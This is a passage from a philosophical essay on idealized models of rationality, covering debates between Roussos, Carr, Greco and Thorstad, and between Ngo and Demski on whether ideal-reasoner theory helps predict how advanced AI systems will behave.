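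Colyvan's view would fail for any assumption we had an independent reason to satisfy, such as the reason the swaps give for transitivity. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, doubts that even transitivity has a fixed status. In Veit's view, there is no one true theory of rationality, and whether transitivity belongs in a model depends on what the model is for.

Roussos thinks that because Bayesianism mixes demands with conveniences, philosophers must choose whether to treat it as a theory or a model. If they treat it as a theory, they must take all its assumptions literally. The standard version, for example, assumes that a rational agent has a credence in every proposition. If that is a genuine demand, a person who has never heard of cydophines violates it. If it isn't, the theory contains a falsehood, and philosophers have no method for separating its false parts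 from the true ones. Modellers do have such methods, so Roussos concludes that philosophers should think of themselves as modellers.

Suppose a woman thinks A more likely than B, and B more likely than C, but has never compared A with C. Transitivity, read literally, requires her to think A more likely than C. Under the reading Roussos describes, it requires only that any opinion she forms about A and C fit the other two. The model then describes a completed version of her beliefs rather than the beliefs she has. There may be several ways to complete them, each with different credences, so the exact credences in the model may mean nothing. A result proved in the model applies to her only with qualifications, and only for the purposes the model was built for.

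Modelling also makes it easier to dodge criticism, since a defender can always say that an awkward case lies outside the model's scope. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe wants readers to take every implication of her account of vague language literally, so that a counterexample can refute it. Roussos answers that modellers should state their scope in advance. His argument would fail if someone produced a set of Bayesian assumptions that could all be defended as genuine demands of rationality, because theorising would then be an option again.

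Beck and Jahn tentatively prefer a different account, on which a good model guides us by capturing the pattern in judgements we already have reason to trust and extending it to cases where we have no such judgements. Roussos objects that a good fit to familiar cases is no reason to expect success in unfamiliar ones, unless something explains the fit. Urn problems raise this same difficulty, because a model could match all our judgements about coloured chips and still give us no way to tell where to stop using it.

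### Ideals for people who cannot meet them

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Jennifer Carr defends the opposite view, that the demands of perfect rationality are real and apply to everyone. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at six, and at 5:40 she is an hour's drive away. She ought to return them by six, but given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because only the second takes her location as fixed. Similarly, a person ought never to forget evidence, but a person who has forgotten some ought to have credences that fit what they remember. Ideal norms are the ones that take none of our mental limitations as fixed.

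Carr thinks these norms deserve study because the standards for limited reasoners are partly conventional. Suppose someone jumps from the basic axioms of arithmetic straight to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference can never lead from a truth to a falsehood, but most people would say he isn't entitled to the conclusion without a proof. Carr thinks this is because people need to trust one another's reasoning, and can do so only if they share a manageable set of accepted steps. A different set might have worked equally well, just as people in a country could drive on either side of the road. A perfect reasoner doesn't need to choose a set, because it can use every valid step.

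In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes rejects the claim about convention and bases the standards for limited reasoners on reliability instead. Evidence that one manageable set of steps leads people to the truth more reliably than any other would support Hughes against Carr. Carr's contrast would also weaken if the ideal itself contained arbitrary choices, for instance if two perfect reasoners could start from different priors without either being at fault.

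Even if Carr is right, a norm can apply to every reasoner without being good advice for all of them. The two urns may reveal something that every reasoner ought to do, but Carr agrees that getting closer to the ideal is not always an improvement, as with the newspaper reader whose two errors cancelled. *The End of Decision Theory* goes further. It recommends studying ideal deciders because they help to explain real behaviour, but warns against imitating them because much of what they do makes sense only for beings unlike us.

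### A patchwork of models

Daniel Greco's 2023 book *Idealization in Epistemology* offers a less demanding approach called modest modelling. According to Thorstad's review of the book, *Idealization in epistemology*, a modest modeller expects a patchwork of overlapping and partly false models, and chooses among them using good judgement rather than a master rule.

Greco borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east–west, that the nearby railway ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Greco would use one consistent model, in which the street runs east–west, to explain how Lewis gave directions along the street, and another to explain his decisions about trains. Lessons from small problems fit easily into this approach, because a model of a two-urn problem only has to be useful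 in similar situations.

Thorstad mainly criticises Greco for not applying this modesty to Bayesian models. Greco argues that explanations of behaviour never need plain belief, the kind a person either has or lacks, because credences can explain the same behaviour. If full Bayesian calculation is too hard for people, Greco thinks they can use Bayesian models of small worlds. Thorstad replies that this is a factual claim about the mind, and that the evidence varies from one area to another. Bayesian models are popular in research on perception and memory, but they have done less well in explaining how people monitor their own thinking. For example, people judge their own memory differently from other people's, which is puzzling if they apply the same Bayesian calculation to both. The difference is easier to explain if a feeling of confidence accompanies their own memories, since they cannot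 feel it for anyone else's.

A small-world Bayesian model that predicted this difference in advance would count against Thorstad. It is harder to say what would count against modest modelling in general, because a modest modeller can respond to any failure by switching to another model. A single framework that predicted better than the patchwork of models in every area would refute it most clearly. Without such a framework, modellers can be shown wrong only if they say beforehand which model they will use. Greco, like Savage, leaves that choice to judgement, and most mistakes about how far a model's lessons reach would occur in making it.

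### Momentum or fitness?

Researchers who try to predict how very capable AI systems will behave have had a similar dispute. Some of them study ideal reasoners, hoping that advanced systems will resemble them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that this would work, because he thought these researchers were treating rationality like momentum when it was more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition that holds everywhere, so a physicist can learn about planets from two colliding trolleys. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the organism's whole body and environment. We can learn little about whales from what makes a beetle fit on one island.

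Abram Demski, who worked on such theories at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that rationality was probably closer to fitness but denied that this made the work less valuable. Biologists learned a great deal from the theory of evolution even though fitness has no simple formula. A theory of reasoning could be just as useful without being exact.

Ngo then restated the objection as one about limiting cases. It makes sense to call one animal fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" may mean nothing, and an animal that lived forever and had infinitely many young is not helpful to study. Likewise, one reasoner can be more intelligent than another even if there is no such thing as perfect rationality. On this version of the objection, there may well be a good theory of intelligence, but researchers are more likely to find it by studying how actual minds work than by studying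 the limiting case.

Demski partly accepted this, but replied that the work aims to adapt the ideal to reasoners with limited resources. Logical induction, for instance, replaces the demand for instant certainty about every theorem with an account of how a reasoner improves over time. Ngo answered that if the starting point makes no sense, adapting it is unlikely to get far. Demski pointed to probability theory, which began with games of chance and which statisticians everywhere now use. That is an impressive example of lessons from small problems applying to large ones, but it is only one example, and we remember it because it succeeded.

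In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo questions how much the ideal Bayesian can teach us about reasoning. One example is a machine that consists only of a table listing the best action for every possible series of observations. A table for just 300 yes-or-no observations would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The machine would act perfectly without reasoning, so studying it would teach us nothing about reasoning. Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian is similar, because it works out the consequences of every possible universe. Imitating it can also be a mistake. People benefit from making predictions in advance, because once they know a result they tend to persuade themselves that they expected it. An ideal Bayesian doesn't need to, since it can assess the evidence equally well afterwards.

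One reader of the essay compared the ideal Bayesian to a Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work, and an engineer can use this limit to judge how much room for improvement is left. Small problems provide similar limits. In the game with four buttons, researchers measured every player against the best possible success rate. But the Carnot limit holds for every heat engine, whereas the limit in the game depends on knowing exactly how often each button lights up red. A doctor facing an undescribed disease doesn't have the probabilities needed to calculate such a limit.

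If work on ideal reasoners led to methods that improved limited reasoners' judgement in problems where nobody supplies the probabilities, that would weaken Ngo's doubts. Demski would have less reason for hope if such methods kept coming from trial and error, without drawing on that work. Logical induction does not yet settle the disagreement, because nobody can use it in practice.
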